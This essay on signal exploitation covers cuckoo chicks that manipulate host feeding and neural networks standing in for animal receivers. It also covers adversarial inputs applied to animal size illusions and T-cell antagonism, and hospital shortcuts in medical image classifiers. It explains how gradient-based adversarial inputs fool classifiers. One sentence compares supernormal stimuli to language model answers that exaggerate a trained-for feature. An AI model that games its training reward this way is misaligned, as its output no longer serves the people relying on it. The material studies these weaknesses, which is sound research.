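The cuckoo's calls also suggest that hosts use a chick's calls to judge how much to feed it, not whether it is their own. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared the calls of four European host species with those of the cuckoos they raise. Note structure differed between the hosts but not between their cuckoos. Cuckoos with different hosts did call at different rates, which may reflect differences in how the hosts decide how much to feed. If these hosts rejected chicks with the wrong voice, selection should also have favoured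 cuckoos that matched their hosts' notes.

### Wing patches and supernormal stimuli

Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species whose chick also evicts its nestmates, adds to the visual cue instead. The chick has a patch of coloured skin at the bend of each wing and shows a patch to its foster parents when they arrive with food (Tanaka and Ueda 2005, *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*). Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda (2005), in *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo*, found that the patch's yellow is very similar to that of the chick's gape. The chick displays the patch more often the longer it has gone without food (Rivers 2007).

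To test whether the patches bring in food, the researchers painted them black. The painted chicks got less food, according to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*. The researchers said the patches do not look much like open mouths, but the host, a small bird called the red-flanked bluetail, apparently cannot tell the difference in a fairly dark nest.

Both chicks' signals could count as supernormal stimuli, like the artificial egg that herring gulls prefer to their own, depending on the natural object used for comparison. A cuckoo's call is supernormal compared with one warbler chick's, because it brings more food. It is faster than a brood's call but brings no more food. A brood is probably the better comparison, since recorded brood calls brought the thrush chick just as much food as the cuckoo's call did. The cuckoo exaggerates one cue to get as much food as an ordinary brood. Davies suggests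 that demanding more may not benefit the cuckoo, because parents can work harder for a short time but may not be able to keep it up.

The painting experiment shows that the hawk-cuckoo's wing patches increase feeding, but not that a patch has a stronger effect than a real gape. The artificial gull egg is a clearer example of a supernormal stimulus, as are language model answers that exaggerate a feature rewarded in training, if the term can apply to them. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Signal exploitation by parasitic young in birds*, avoid part of this difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of exploitation. Some parasites exploit signals that the host's own young use with their parents, and others exploit a sensory response that plays no part in that communication. The cuckoo's call is an example of the first kind, and so is the wing patch if the host mistakes it for a gape.

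Biologists long assumed that the cuckoo's red mouth was a supernormal stimulus too. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) tested this in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo is not a supernormal stimulus* by reddening the mouths of some host chicks. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave these chicks no more food than the others. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011) object in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* that such experiments did not account for how birds see colour. This is a fair criticism, because people chose the artificial red by eye. The result still counts against the simple claim that redder mouths get more food.

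The effect of cuckoo calls also varies between species. North American red-winged blackbirds fed more when they heard cuckoo calls. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood-Parasitic Nestlings*, expected the same from barn swallows in north-eastern China, where cuckoos rarely use swallow nests. They played an hour of calls beside nests with well-grown swallow chicks and counted the parents' visits. Males fed less often during cuckoo calls than during silence, whether the recorded cuckoo was raised by warblers or swallows. Females fed less often only during the calls of warbler-raised cuckoos.

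Calls that increase feeding in one host can therefore reduce it in another. The experiment provides less evidence about why. Recordings of swallow chicks had no consistent effect on feeding either, so it is unclear whether swallows respond to a loudspeaker as they would to chicks. Also, all the recordings of a swallow-raised cuckoo came from one bird.

### The cost of learning the wrong chick

None of this explains why the warblers do not reject the cuckoo chick. Davies describes an explanation that the biologist Arnon Lotem published in 1993. Hosts learn what their own eggs look like, and Lotem asked what would happen if they learned to recognise their chicks in the same way, from the first brood they raised.

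A warbler with a cuckoo's egg in its first clutch sees that egg beside its own, so at worst it learns to accept both kinds. But if the egg hatches, the cuckoo chick is soon alone in the nest. A warbler that learned from this brood would learn to recognize the cuckoo as its own chick and would reject its real young in every later brood. Lotem calls this misimprinting.

A made-up example shows how harmful it could be. Suppose 100 pairs each breed three times, and one nest in five gets a cuckoo chick. If the pairs accept every chick, they raise 240 broods of their own.

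Now suppose that the pairs learn from their first brood. Eighty of them see their own chicks first. They raise those 80 broods and 128 of their 160 later ones, and they reject the cuckoo in the remaining 32. By then the cuckoo has destroyed their eggs, so rejecting it only gives them time to try again. If a late attempt produces a quarter of a brood on average, the 32 rejections add eight broods, making 216 in total.

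The other 20 pairs see a cuckoo chick first and never raise any young of their own. Of these pairs' 40 later nests, 32 have no cuckoo, but the pairs reject their own chicks in all 32. Learning to recognise chicks therefore gains eight broods and loses 32.

Raising the number of cuckoos does not help. Let *p* be the share of nests with a cuckoo chick, *N* the number of breeding attempts, and *s* the value of a repeat attempt as a share of a full brood. On average, the difference per pair is

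*learning − accepting = −(N − 1) · p · (1 − p) · (1 − s)*

This is negative whenever some but not all nests have cuckoos, the birds breed more than once, and a repeat attempt is worth less than a full brood. When cuckoos are more common, birds that learned correctly have more cuckoo chicks to reject, but more birds learn the wrong chick. If the birds learn to recognise eggs instead, the 20 unlucky pairs do no worse than if they had accepted everything, and correctly rejecting a cuckoo egg can save most of the clutch.

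If Lotem is right, hosts should also be more likely to recognise a parasitic chick when it grows up beside their own young, because the parents then see both. *Vidua* finches, African parasites that do not evict their nestmates, partly fit this prediction because their chicks closely copy the mouth patterns of host chicks. More generally, parasitic chicks are more likely to resemble host chicks when the two grow up together. This evidence is indirect because the resemblance could also help a parasite compete for food.

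The argument rules out only one way of recognising chicks. It does not apply to a bird born knowing what its chicks look like, or to one that rejects chicks by some other rule.

### Rarity, time and the defences against eggs

A host could desert a suspicious chick without having learned what its own chicks look like. The rule might be to leave a nest with only one chick in it when there are cuckoos nearby. Such a rule would still cause errors. If the host deserts a share *m* of its own broods by mistake, and for simplicity always deserts a cuckoo, the rule pays when

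*p · s > (1 − p) · m · (1 − s)*

The table gives the highest error rate at which the host would break even.

| Nests with a cuckoo chick | Repeat attempt worth a quarter of a brood | Repeat attempt worth three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 8 percent | 75 percent |
| 5 percent | 2 percent | 16 percent |

A host that rarely meets a cuckoo chick benefits from rejecting chicks only if it seldom rejects its own by mistake. In *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, Grim (2006) compared the published explanations for why hosts accept parasitic chicks and concluded that this rarity was the most likely general one. Lack of ability is a poor explanation, because birds of nearly every group have abilities they could use to recognise a foreign chick. Grim also argues that hosts make parasitic chicks rarer by rejecting eggs, so chick rejection should evolve mainly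 in hosts that have to accept the parasite's eggs, for example because the eggs match their own too closely.

Britton (2009), in *Evolution in a host-parasite system*, reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model of host and parasite numbers. In the model, a defence spreads if hosts with it leave more offspring than hosts without it at the current number of parasites. With values for reed warblers, rejecting eggs and rejecting chicks can each be better than no defence. But once egg rejection has spread, cuckoos never become common enough for chick rejection to be an advantage. Britton calls this strategy-blocking. With values for the superb fairy-wren, a small Australian bird, chick rejection blocks egg rejection instead.

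Britton traces the difference to what happens after a bird deserts its nest. Fairy-wrens have a longer breeding season and their eggs hatch sooner, so they have a much better chance of raising another brood that year. As the right-hand column of the table shows, a better chance of raising another brood increases the benefit of deserting a cuckoo and reduces the loss from deserting one's own young by mistake.

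The blocking argument is weaker for reed warblers than it may appear, because they accept most real cuckoo eggs and so egg rejection prevents only a minority of cuckoo chicks. By Grim's reasoning, hosts that accept so many eggs are also candidates for chick rejection. But across Britain as a whole, cuckoos parasitize only about 6 percent of reed warbler nests. That rate alone puts the warblers near the bottom row of the table, and if they have little time for a second breeding attempt, deserting cuckoo chicks would benefit them only if they very rarely deserted their own broods by mistake.

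Another possibility is that the warblers have not yet had time to evolve chick rejection. Such a lag does occur with eggs. Birds that have long been hosts of the North American cowbird reject its eggs more than recent hosts do. Reed warblers have had time to evolve egg rejection, and cuckoos have had time to evolve matching eggs, but that doesn't show how long a defence against chicks would take. Britton knew of no host that rejected both the eggs and the chicks of its parasite. Lag could explain the absence of such hosts if every known case were still at an early stage, but it does not explain why fairy-wrens reject chicks and not eggs.

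### Hosts that do reject chicks

When Davies wrote his review in 1999, Australian hosts seemed to have few defences. Researchers had not found them rejecting odd eggs. One explanation was that the long breeding season allowed a host to raise a cuckoo and still have a brood of its own. Davies objected that this did not explain why hosts raised the cuckoo at all.

*Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection of brood parasitic young* (Langmore, Hunt and Kilner, 2003) reports that superb fairy-wrens sometimes desert bronze-cuckoo chicks. It argues that this defence evolves once cuckoos have got past the hosts' defences at the egg stage. The chick has already thrown out the fairy-wrens' own young by the time they desert it, but deserting saves them time for another breeding attempt.

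These cuckoos evict their nestmates, so by Lotem's argument fairy-wrens should not learn to recognise chicks from their first brood. They must either avoid misimprinting or use a different rule. Langmore and colleagues later found that fairy-wrens are more likely to reject a chick when adult cuckoos are around. Fairy-wrens thus seem to combine cues when judging chicks, much as reed warblers do when judging eggs.

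The cuckoos' chicks fit this interpretation. Fairy-wrens are less likely to reject the chick of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, which sounds like their own young, than the chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which does not. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010) argues that chick rejection caused this mimicry to evolve. In New Caledonia, the shining bronze-cuckoo's chicks mimic several visual features of their host's young, which can be bright or dark. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* reports only bright cuckoo chicks there, with white down that makes them look more like both kinds of host chick.

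Similar calls are weaker evidence than similar looks that hosts reject cuckoo chicks, because similar calls could also get a cuckoo chick more food. Newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos call like the chicks of fairy-wrens, their usual hosts. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes how their calls gradually become very similar to those of buff-rumped thornbill chicks when an experimenter moves them to a thornbill nest. A chick could learn the right call by repeating whatever brought food, even if its hosts never rejected chicks.

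Grim and colleagues reported in 2003 that reed warblers deserted about 15 percent of cuckoo chicks, contrary to Davies's earlier statement that hosts never reject the chick. They suggested that the warblers might do this without recognising the cuckoo. A young cuckoo stays in the nest for about 20 days, for example, so parents that desert any brood needing food for unusually long would abandon some cuckoos.

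## Neural networks trained to stand in for animal receivers

Experiments at nests show which changes to an egg or a chick alter a bird's behaviour, but they do not reveal the rule in the bird's brain, and each nest allows only a few tests. Some biologists therefore train an artificial neural network to stand in for the receiver, giving it a task that the animal faces and then finding out which inputs cause errors. They can run the network thousands of times, switch off any input, and calculate which change to a signal would affect the network most.

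The method goes back to the zoologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak. In a 1993 paper, described in Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, they used a small network whose input represented a male bird with a certain tail length and whose output was the strength of a female's response. They trained it with a procedure that imitates natural selection, and offered the result as an explanation of why females are choosy. A year later they let networks and coloured patterns evolve together, and the patterns became symmetrical. Enquist and Arak proposed that symmetry in nature may be a by-product of the need to recognise things from any angle.

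Bullock and Cliff, in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, repeated Enquist and Arak's 1994 simulation and also got symmetrical patterns. Enquist and Arak had rotated their patterns only by quarter turns. When Bullock and Cliff added rotations at 22.5-degree intervals, the patterns evolved towards a single bold colour instead, which showed that the complex symmetry had come from how the programmers presented the patterns. Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, objected more broadly that very simple networks may not respond to exaggerated signals as real animals do, so their resemblance to animals that prefer supernormal stimuli may be superficial. They viewed larger networks that reproduce known properties of real visual systems more favourably.

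### Why biting flies approach blue cloth

Tsetse flies, horse flies and most other biting flies that are active by day approach blue objects, although blue things are rare where they live. To control tsetse, which spread sleeping sickness, people put out blue cloth treated with insecticide. Santer, Akanyeti and colleagues (2023), in *Why are biting flies attracted to blue objects?*, compared two explanations. Flies might mistake blue cloth for an animal to bite, or for a shaded place to rest, since the light under trees is slightly blue.

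Most of a fly's eye has five types of light receptor, which respond to different wavelengths. The team calculated each receptor's signal from three measured curves: the light that falls on a surface, the share the surface reflects, and the receptor's sensitivity. They multiplied the three at each wavelength and added the products. They then divided by the total for an average leaf in open light, because receptors adapt to their background, and took the logarithm. An average leaf in the open therefore gives a signal of zero in all five receptors.

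The surfaces were 72 leaves and 72 samples of fur and feathers in black, grey, brown and orange. Each appeared once in open light and once in woodland shade, giving 288 examples of five numbers each. Some networks learned to separate animals from leaves, and others to separate shaded surfaces from unshaded ones. Each network had only three units between the inputs and the output. For each task, the team trained 100 networks on 60 percent of the examples and kept the best. They did this for 20 different random splits, then tested each of the 20 networks they had kept on the examples left out of its training.

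The shade networks were right 99.8 percent of the time. A single receptor was enough, because the woodland light was only 4.4 percent as bright as the open light. The animal networks were right 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With one receptor they did little better than guessing, but some pairs of receptors did about as well as all five. Three of the four best pairs combined the green-sensitive receptor with one that responds to blue.

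To find out how the five-input networks worked, the team fixed one input at a time at its median value. This made no difference to the shade networks, but the animal networks fell to chance whichever input the team fixed. In the examples whose label changed, a stronger signal from the main blue-sensitive receptor tended to push the label towards "animal", and a stronger green signal pushed it towards "leaf". This suggested that the networks were comparing receptors, so fixing any one input spoiled the comparison.

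Santer and colleagues then gave the networks the signals from eleven fabrics used against flies, none of which had appeared in training. Seven were blue, three black and one violet. In open light, at least 15 of the 20 animal networks labelled each fabric as an animal, and none of the shade networks labelled any fabric as shaded. The result favours the first explanation, that blue cloth resembles a host.

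A network can label a cloth as an animal even if no mammal has the cloth's colour. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the network subtracts the green signal from the blue one and that an average leaf scores zero. A brown hide that reflects twice as much blue as the leaf and the same amount of green scores ln 2, or about 0.7. A blue cloth that reflects four times as much blue as the leaf and half as much green scores ln 8, or about 2.1. The cloth is therefore further than the hide in the direction that the network associates with animals. Dimming the light lowers both signals about equally and leaves the difference almost unchanged, which is why shade had little effect on the animal labels.

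### Five channels but only one cue

The animal network compared signals from five receptors but still misclassified blue cloth. All five receptors measure light from the same surface, so a single dye sets all their signals at once. The number of inputs is therefore a poor measure of how hard a system is to fool. Cloth only has to be the right colour to fool this network, whereas a host may still detect a cuckoo at the nest even if the cuckoo's egg is a perfect match.

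The shade networks kept working when any one receptor was silenced, so they would survive a broken sensor. This does not show that they were robust in general, because all five inputs measured brightness, and anything that made a surface dark enough would mislead them all together.

Real tsetse flies can use smell as well as colour. Santer and colleagues expect them to need both, because bark, dead plants, rocks and soil have reflectance curves much like those of fur, so colour alone cannot identify a host. Savannah tsetse, which live where much of the background is dry and brown, respond more to odour than tsetse that live along rivers. Odour is closer to an independent cue, since dyeing a cloth does not make it smell of cattle, and trappers who want both cues have to add an odour lure.

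The networks' error does not quite fit the definition of shortcut learning either, because the blue–green comparison still separates most animals from leaves wherever there are leaves. It fails on a kind of object that was absent from training. The networks also had no better feature available, so no core feature went unused.

### What flies and beetles do in the field

A network of this kind shows that comparing blue with green would be an efficient way for a fly to find animals among leaves, but not that flies do this. Several different pairs of receptors did about equally well, and Santer and colleagues say that their approach cannot identify which comparison a real fly's nervous system makes. But they cite one observation in favour of the host explanation, which is that tsetse caught at coloured targets in the field are relatively starved.

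Later field results are mixed. Okal, Akinyi and Santer (2025), in *Developing targets to control multiple pest fly species*, compared violet, blue and black polyester in Kenya, with a grid of electrocuting wires over each cloth. All 20 animal networks had labelled violet polyester as an animal. The violet cloth caught more stable flies and house flies than the other two colours. Female *Glossina pallidipes* tsetse came to violet and black in similar numbers and to blue less often, while the males showed no significant preference. The networks do not explain why black attracted more females than blue, because on average they labelled black fabrics as animals less often than blue ones. The experiment is also only an indirect test of the networks, because researchers had designed the violet cloth before the networks existed, using statistical models of receptor signals and catches.

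Santer and colleagues suggest more broadly that comparing blue with green is a good way to notice anything that is not a leaf. They use this idea to explain why bees and other pollinators with no experience of flowers prefer blue. House flies do not bite, so the idea also fits their preference for violet better than a search for something to bite.

Catches are an imperfect measure of what attracts a fly. *The Sensory Ecology of Tsetse Flies*, a 2026 review, points out that tsetse often circle a target and that many never land. Okal and colleagues had no wires beside the cloth to catch circling flies. Because tsetse land more readily on black than on blue, this could explain some of black's success. The review also describes an unresolved conflict over ultraviolet light, which strongly attracts tsetse in the laboratory, although cloths that reflect it do comparatively badly in the field. The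 networks can't help resolve this conflict because neither the leaves nor the animals in their training data reflected much ultraviolet.

The calculated inputs may be wrong too. Okal and colleagues discuss a red fabric that caught about as many stable flies as blue fabric did in other researchers' traps, although it mainly reflects wavelengths that flies supposedly cannot see. The flies may have seen the red fabric as black, or they may see further into the red than the standard receptor curves indicate.

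A study of jewel beetles comes closer to a test on real animals. The emerald ash borer, a jewel beetle that kills ash trees in North America, feeds on leaves and lays its eggs on bark. Green traps catch more of these beetles, but purple traps catch a higher proportion of females. Santer and Akanyeti (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to explain the attraction of jewel beetles*, trained networks to separate 80 oak leaves from 80 pieces of oak bark, using the signals of jewel beetle photoreceptors. With blue, green and red receptors, the networks were more than 99 percent accurate. They always labelled a standard green trap as a leaf. Most labelled one purple trap as bark, but their labels for another purple trap, which reflects less red, were split.

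Santer and Akanyeti then reduced the networks' method to one number, the green signal divided by the sum of the blue and red signals, and compared it with catches from a field study published in 2010. The most leaf-like traps caught the most females, and female catches rose again, less steeply, towards the most bark-like traps. The rise at the bark end was weaker for males, as expected if only females need bark. The agreement is encouraging, but the curve was fitted to catches that were already known. A harder test would be to make traps in new colours chosen using the formula and count their catches.

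### Birds that change to look larger

The makers of blue traps found an effective colour largely by trying out cloth, but someone with access to a network can calculate what will mislead it. The calculation used to adjust the weights in training can also show, with the weights held fixed, which way to change each pixel to move the network's answer towards a chosen error. An input altered on purpose to make a network fail is called an adversarial input. In a well-known case, changes too slight for people to notice made a network label a picture of a panda as a "gibbon".

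Adversarial inputs are a kind of optimised mimicry, in which the signal changes step by step towards whatever produces the response while the receiver's rule stays the same. An adversarial input only has to affect the features that the network uses, so it need not resemble anything that normally gets the response. A *Photuris* female, by contrast, copies a real *Photinus* answer.

*Sensory cheating* (Laan and de Polavieja, 2018) applied the calculation to contests between animals. In many species, two rivals compare sizes and the smaller one withdraws without a fight, so an animal would gain by looking larger than it is. Biologists usually explain that signals stay honest because they are too demanding for a weak animal to produce, but a visual illusion might take little effort.

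Laan and de Polavieja built 40,000 small images by placing a model bird on natural backgrounds. The bird was 20 to 40 pixels tall and varied in position, angle and brightness. A network with four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image, learned to estimate the bird's height accurately. They then took a small, a medium and a large bird and repeatedly altered their pixels in the direction that raised the network's estimate. At each step they averaged this direction over 128 images with different backgrounds and angles, because a body pattern, unlike an attack on one photograph, has to work wherever the bird stands.

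The network's size estimates for all three birds increased considerably. The birds' edges became stronger, their centres darker, and they took on colours that were absent from the training images. Patterns developed against one network usually also misled four others trained from different starting weights and with the examples in a different order. This matters for the biology because a cheat has to deceive many rivals, and no two brains are wired identically. Patterns could also work across a range of viewing distances if the calculation that produced them took distance into account.

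The network's estimates still ranked the large bird above the medium one and the medium one above the small one, perhaps because a bigger body has more pixels to alter. A rival that relied on these estimates would overestimate every opponent's size but still withdraw from the right ones. Laan and de Polavieja conclude that the signal stays reliable despite the cheating.

That conclusion depends on birds of every size changing at the same pace. But a new pattern would start in a few individuals, so a small bird with an exaggerated pattern might outrank a larger bird with a plain one. The network also never adapted to the cheats. Laan and de Polavieja defend this by arguing that no bird gains by judging size differently from the others while the ranking holds, but they accept that this defence may fail for mate choice. Natural selection also can't perform the calculation they used. It can only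 favour existing patterns that happen to do better, so the simulation shows that effective illusions exist for this network, but not that birds would evolve them.

They suggest that the bright colours of male guppies may work partly in this way on females. There is some direct evidence on the separate question of whether brains are susceptible to such patterns at all. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports an effect on people, though it stresses how much human vision differs from a network trained on still photographs.

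### Molecules that silence an immune cell

T cells, a type of white blood cell, are receivers without brains. They have to respond to foreign molecules and ignore the body's own. Both bind to receptors on the cell's surface, but foreign ones tend to stay attached for longer. The cell registers only chemical totals across roughly 30,000 receptors, not each attachment separately. Certain molecules that would not trigger a response themselves can stop the cell from responding to foreign ones that are still present. Immunologists call this antagonism, and some have proposed that it helps HIV escape the immune system. *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making* (Rademaker, Bengio and François, 2019) shows that a standard model of the cell's decision has the same mathematical weakness as a simple image classifier.

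In the model, a receptor goes through a series of chemical steps while a molecule is attached, so molecules that stay longer get further. One branch of the chemistry activates the cell and another represses it. Suppose there are *L*ᵢ molecules of type *i*, that they stay attached for a time *τ*ᵢ, and that all types attach equally readily. The output is

*T = Σ Lᵢ τᵢᴺ / Σ Lᵢ τᵢᵐ*

where *N* is larger than *m*, and the cell responds if *T* is above a threshold. With only one type of molecule, *L* cancels and leaves *τ* to the power *N − m*. The cell can therefore judge how long molecules bind without being misled by how many there are. In a mixture, the quantities no longer cancel. In the simplest version, with *N* = 1 and *m* = 0, *T* is the average binding time, and a crowd of briefly binding molecules drags it down.

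The table starts with 100 foreign molecules that bind for 6 units of time. The first two rows use quantities from one of the paper's illustrations, and the last row is invented. Suppose the cell responds when *T* is above 3.

| Molecules added | *T* with *N* = 1, *m* = 0 | *T* with *N* = 2, *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 that bind for 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 that bind for 1 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

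To connect this with adversarial inputs, Rademaker and colleagues took a standard attack on images, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount *ε* in whichever direction lowers the score. They applied it to the simplest cell model, with receptors in place of pixels. The calculation recommends shortening every binding time slightly and putting a weakly binding molecule on every empty receptor. With *L* foreign molecules and *R* empty receptors, the output falls by a fraction of about

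*(εR/L) / (1 + εR/L)*

With 100 foreign molecules and 30,000 empty receptors, an *ε* of 1/300 is enough to halve the output. Each receptor changes only slightly, but the small changes add up. The same is true of the faint background pixels in a picture.

They also borrow an example from machine learning that bears on the value of having many cues. Suppose the right answer is either +1 or −1, and each of 10,000 features equals 0.03 times the answer plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single feature is almost useless, but the noise in the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the sign of the average is right more than 99 percent of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction makes the sign wrong just as often, although each shift is tiny compared with the noise in a single feature.

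Unlike the fly's five receptors, these features are statistically independent, since the noise in one carries no information about the noise in another. That makes them excellent evidence as long as nobody interferes, but their independence gives no protection against someone who can shift them all at once. Protection against a mimic depends on whether faking one cue leaves the others still to be faked, which also matters for cars that combine several sensors, discussed later.

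The cell's defence is to give weak signals less than their proportional weight. Extra chemical steps raise the binding time to a higher power, which makes a brief attachment count for very little, as the second row of the table shows. Rademaker and colleagues copied this for a small network that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Before a pixel's brightness *x*, between 0 and 1, reaches the network, they replace it with

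*xᴺ / (xᴺ + θᴺ)*

With *N* = 5 and *θ* = 0.5, a background pixel that the attack has raised from 0 to 0.2 drops back to 0.01, while a bright pixel of 0.9 becomes 0.95. This filtered out the attack. It probably helps that handwritten digits are nearly black and white, because the same filter would destroy the information that greys carry in a photograph.

The defended systems have a different weakness. Molecules that bind for an intermediate time still silence the better-defended cell (last row of the table). In images, an attacker can fool the defended network by changing a few pixels strongly rather than many slightly. Rademaker and colleagues added local averaging to counter this. The digits that then crossed the decision boundary also looked ambiguous to people, so it is debatable whether the network was wrong about them.

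Real T cells behave similarly. Their strongest antagonists bind for just less than the threshold time and can weakly activate the cell on their own. The model reproduces this best with *N* = 4 and *m* = 2, but Rademaker and colleagues chose those values to fit the measured responses, so the match is not an independent test of the model. They suggest a new kind of experiment, in which biologists would calculate adversarial mixtures of molecules and test them on living cells.

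## Image classifiers that learn hospital marks and backgrounds

Chest X-rays differ between hospitals because the hospitals use different scanners and treat different patients. In Sterelny's terms, this environment is translucent but not hostile, because nobody benefits when a network misreads an X-ray. Networks have still learned to use the differences between hospitals as shortcuts, and in several cases the shortcut raised the test score that developers relied on.

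### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on new X-rays from all three sources. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a neural network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

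The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources but 0.815 in Indiana. It also scored lower on each training source separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined score was higher because 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at NIH. A network could therefore rank many pairs of X-rays correctly by identifying only which hospital each one came from.

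A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, has an AUC of 0.861. About 92 percent of the test X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20 percent of those without it. In roughly 73 percent of random pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25 percent, both come from the same hospital, and the rule gets half of those right by chance.

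Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps showed that it responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have helped much, because when the team divided each image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough on their own to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95 percent certainty.

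This shows only that the pneumonia networks could have used the hospital an image came from. To test whether they did, the team built five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5 percent of its patients overall had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at those hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
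|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 percent | 1 percent | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 percent | 9 percent | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 percent | 9.9 percent | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A bigger difference between the hospitals raised the score at those hospitals and tended to lower it in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, though the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

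Combining hospitals may have helped. With the natural mixture of cases, the network trained on both sources scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on one (0.725 and 0.756), although the difference could be chance. But a developer who saw only the 0.931 would have seriously overestimated how well the network would perform elsewhere.

### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

Researchers built thousands of programs in 2020 to detect COVID-19 in X-rays and CT scans, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. X-rays of COVID-19 cases were scarce, so developers often combined a new collection of them with a pre-pandemic one. In the combined data, an X-ray's source predicted the diagnosis even better than it had in the pneumonia data.

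DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited programs that detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Most research groups had published directions for training a network but not the network itself, so they built a typical one and made hundreds of variants. Performance fell by half on X-rays from outside the training data, according to their computer science department (Allen School, 2021). It fell just as much when the training X-rays came from a single region.

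The team used several methods to find out what the networks had learned. One was to make saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the left–right tokens, text, arrows or corners of the image. These maps offer clues about what a network uses, but a person still has to interpret them.

The other methods changed the image, which gives stronger evidence. The team trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks under audit usually misclassified the altered X-rays, so at least some of the alterations must have involved features that those networks used. The team also swapped the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and found that the networks' performance depended on the markers. Changing the network design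 made little difference, but better data made a large one.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) recreated the early pandemic situation with 2,597 older NIH X-rays and 535 from a public COVID-19 collection. The COVID-19 collection included some patients without the disease. They built their classifier on PubMedCLIP, a network already trained on a large set of medical images without diagnostic labels. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases, was 88.6 percent.

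That figure combines very different results from the two sources. The classifier was right about every NIH X-ray, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 for 40 percent of the uninfected patients in the newer collection. The team then traced which parts of two positive X-rays led PubMedCLIP to treat them as similar, and found text-like annotations in both. In the newer collection, X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 could have such annotations, which would explain the false alarms.

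Careful data collection can prevent some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether classifiers built to detect only a particular shortcut could separate positive from negative X-rays. Sharpness and contrast were enough to do so in COVIDx, an early collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

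### What current medical models still pick up

Developers now often make a tool for a particular diagnosis by adapting a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, sometimes with text. Several diagnostic tools may share the same model, so they may share its shortcuts.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model that learned to match X-rays with text. They attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, at different depths of its image network and trained each one to detect a disease. One of the diseases was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain. The results were consistent with diffuse cues, such as scanner noise, becoming available in the early layers and local cues, such as drains, in later layers. The final probes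 ranked patients well, but their predicted probabilities were unreliable.

Testing a network at other hospitals, the usual way to detect a shortcut, may not reveal that it relies on drains. Doctors everywhere use drains, so the network could score well at every hospital. It would still miss patients who have not yet been treated, and they are the ones who need the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues had warned about this in 2018.

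Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, could predict which part of a data collection an X-ray came from using the internal values of models that combine X-rays and text. Their evidence is fairly weak because the labels they predicted were folder names, not verified hospitals. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2026 review, cautions that being able to read the hospital or scanner from a model's internal values does not show that the model relies on it for a diagnosis. The same applies to the probes on MedCLIP.

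Editing the images avoids this objection. *RoentMod* describes a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray while preserving the patient's anatomy. Radiologists judged the edited images realistic 93 percent of the time. Tests with these images showed that foundation models and models trained to detect many diseases at once use one disease as a cue for another. Adding edited X-rays to the training data removed this shortcut.

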